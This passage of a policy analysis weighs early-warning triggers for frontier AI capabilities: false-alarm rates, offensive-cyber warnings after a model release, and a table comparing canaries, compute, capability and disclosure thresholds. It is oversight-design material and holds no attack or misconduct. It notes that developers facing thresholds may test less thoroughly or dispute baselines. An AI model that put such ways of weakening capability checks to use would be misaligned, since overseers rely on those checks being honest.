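Early triggers will often be wrong. Ho and colleagues' method gave an alarm 38% of the time when nothing unusual was happening, and on the earlier assumptions only about 21% of its alarms would be correct. Responding to an alarm is then worthwhile only if the benefit when it is correct is more than about 3.8 times the loss when it is false (0.79 / 0.21).

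A few weeks of work by outside reviewers would easily pass this test. Cremer and Whittlestone similarly recommend a low bar for canaries, because wasting some money on monitoring is better than missing something important. Withdrawing a widely used model is much harder to justify on the same evidence.

Some of those customers may be using the model for safety. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in their software. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws on record across 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Part of the increase probably came from spending, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use. Earlier models might also have found many of the same flaws. But if a false alarm had delayed the programme, many of those flaws would have gone unfixed for longer.

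People may also learn to ignore frequent alarms. And if crossing a threshold would burden a company, it has a reason to test less thoroughly, release models at convenient times, or dispute the baseline. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI is adopted slowly also supports waiting for better evidence, though only weakly when the concern is hacking.

It can take months to find out whether an alarm was false. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that frontier AI could transform hacking within months. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record rate of software fixes. On 24 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security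 Centre had seen a marked increase since September. Anyone judging the warning in early autumn might have called it a false alarm.

The increase does not fully confirm the warning, because the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models or illegally resold access. After AISI's test, the NCSC published a stronger warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Most organisations will again have to decide how much to spend on their defences before they know whether attackers will use the new abilities against them.

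A sensible compromise is to set a low bar for inspections and a higher one for restrictions, with a deadline by which reviewers must confirm or dismiss the alarm. Without a deadline, a cautious reviewer could keep asking for more data, and a three-month delay would be too long if progress really were five times as fast as usual.

The best trigger also depends on how recognition actually happens. The table assumes in each column that one of the four views is correct.

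| Trigger | Recognition takes years | Recognition takes months | No agreed moment | A few people know first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canaries | May draw attention to an ignored method once it shows a mapped ability | Add little, because rivals notice anyway | Experts may dispute whether AI has reached a milestone | Fail unless insiders share their results |
| Compute threshold | Misses methods that need little computing | Already covers the leading developers | Avoids the dispute, because it uses a measurable quantity | Can apply before release, but only to large training runs |
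| Capability threshold | Has no effect until someone builds a strong model | Works well if tests are ready | Works for abilities with clear tests, such as hacking | Depends on the company's own tests and honesty |
| Rate-of-progress threshold | Cannot detect a method that nobody uses | Applies only after at least three months | Gives a number, but people can dispute the baseline | Misses models that stay inside the company |
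| Disclosure of internal use | Does not help if insiders overlooked the method too | Saves several weeks | Gives outsiders more evidence, though they may still disagree | Helps most, if companies comply |
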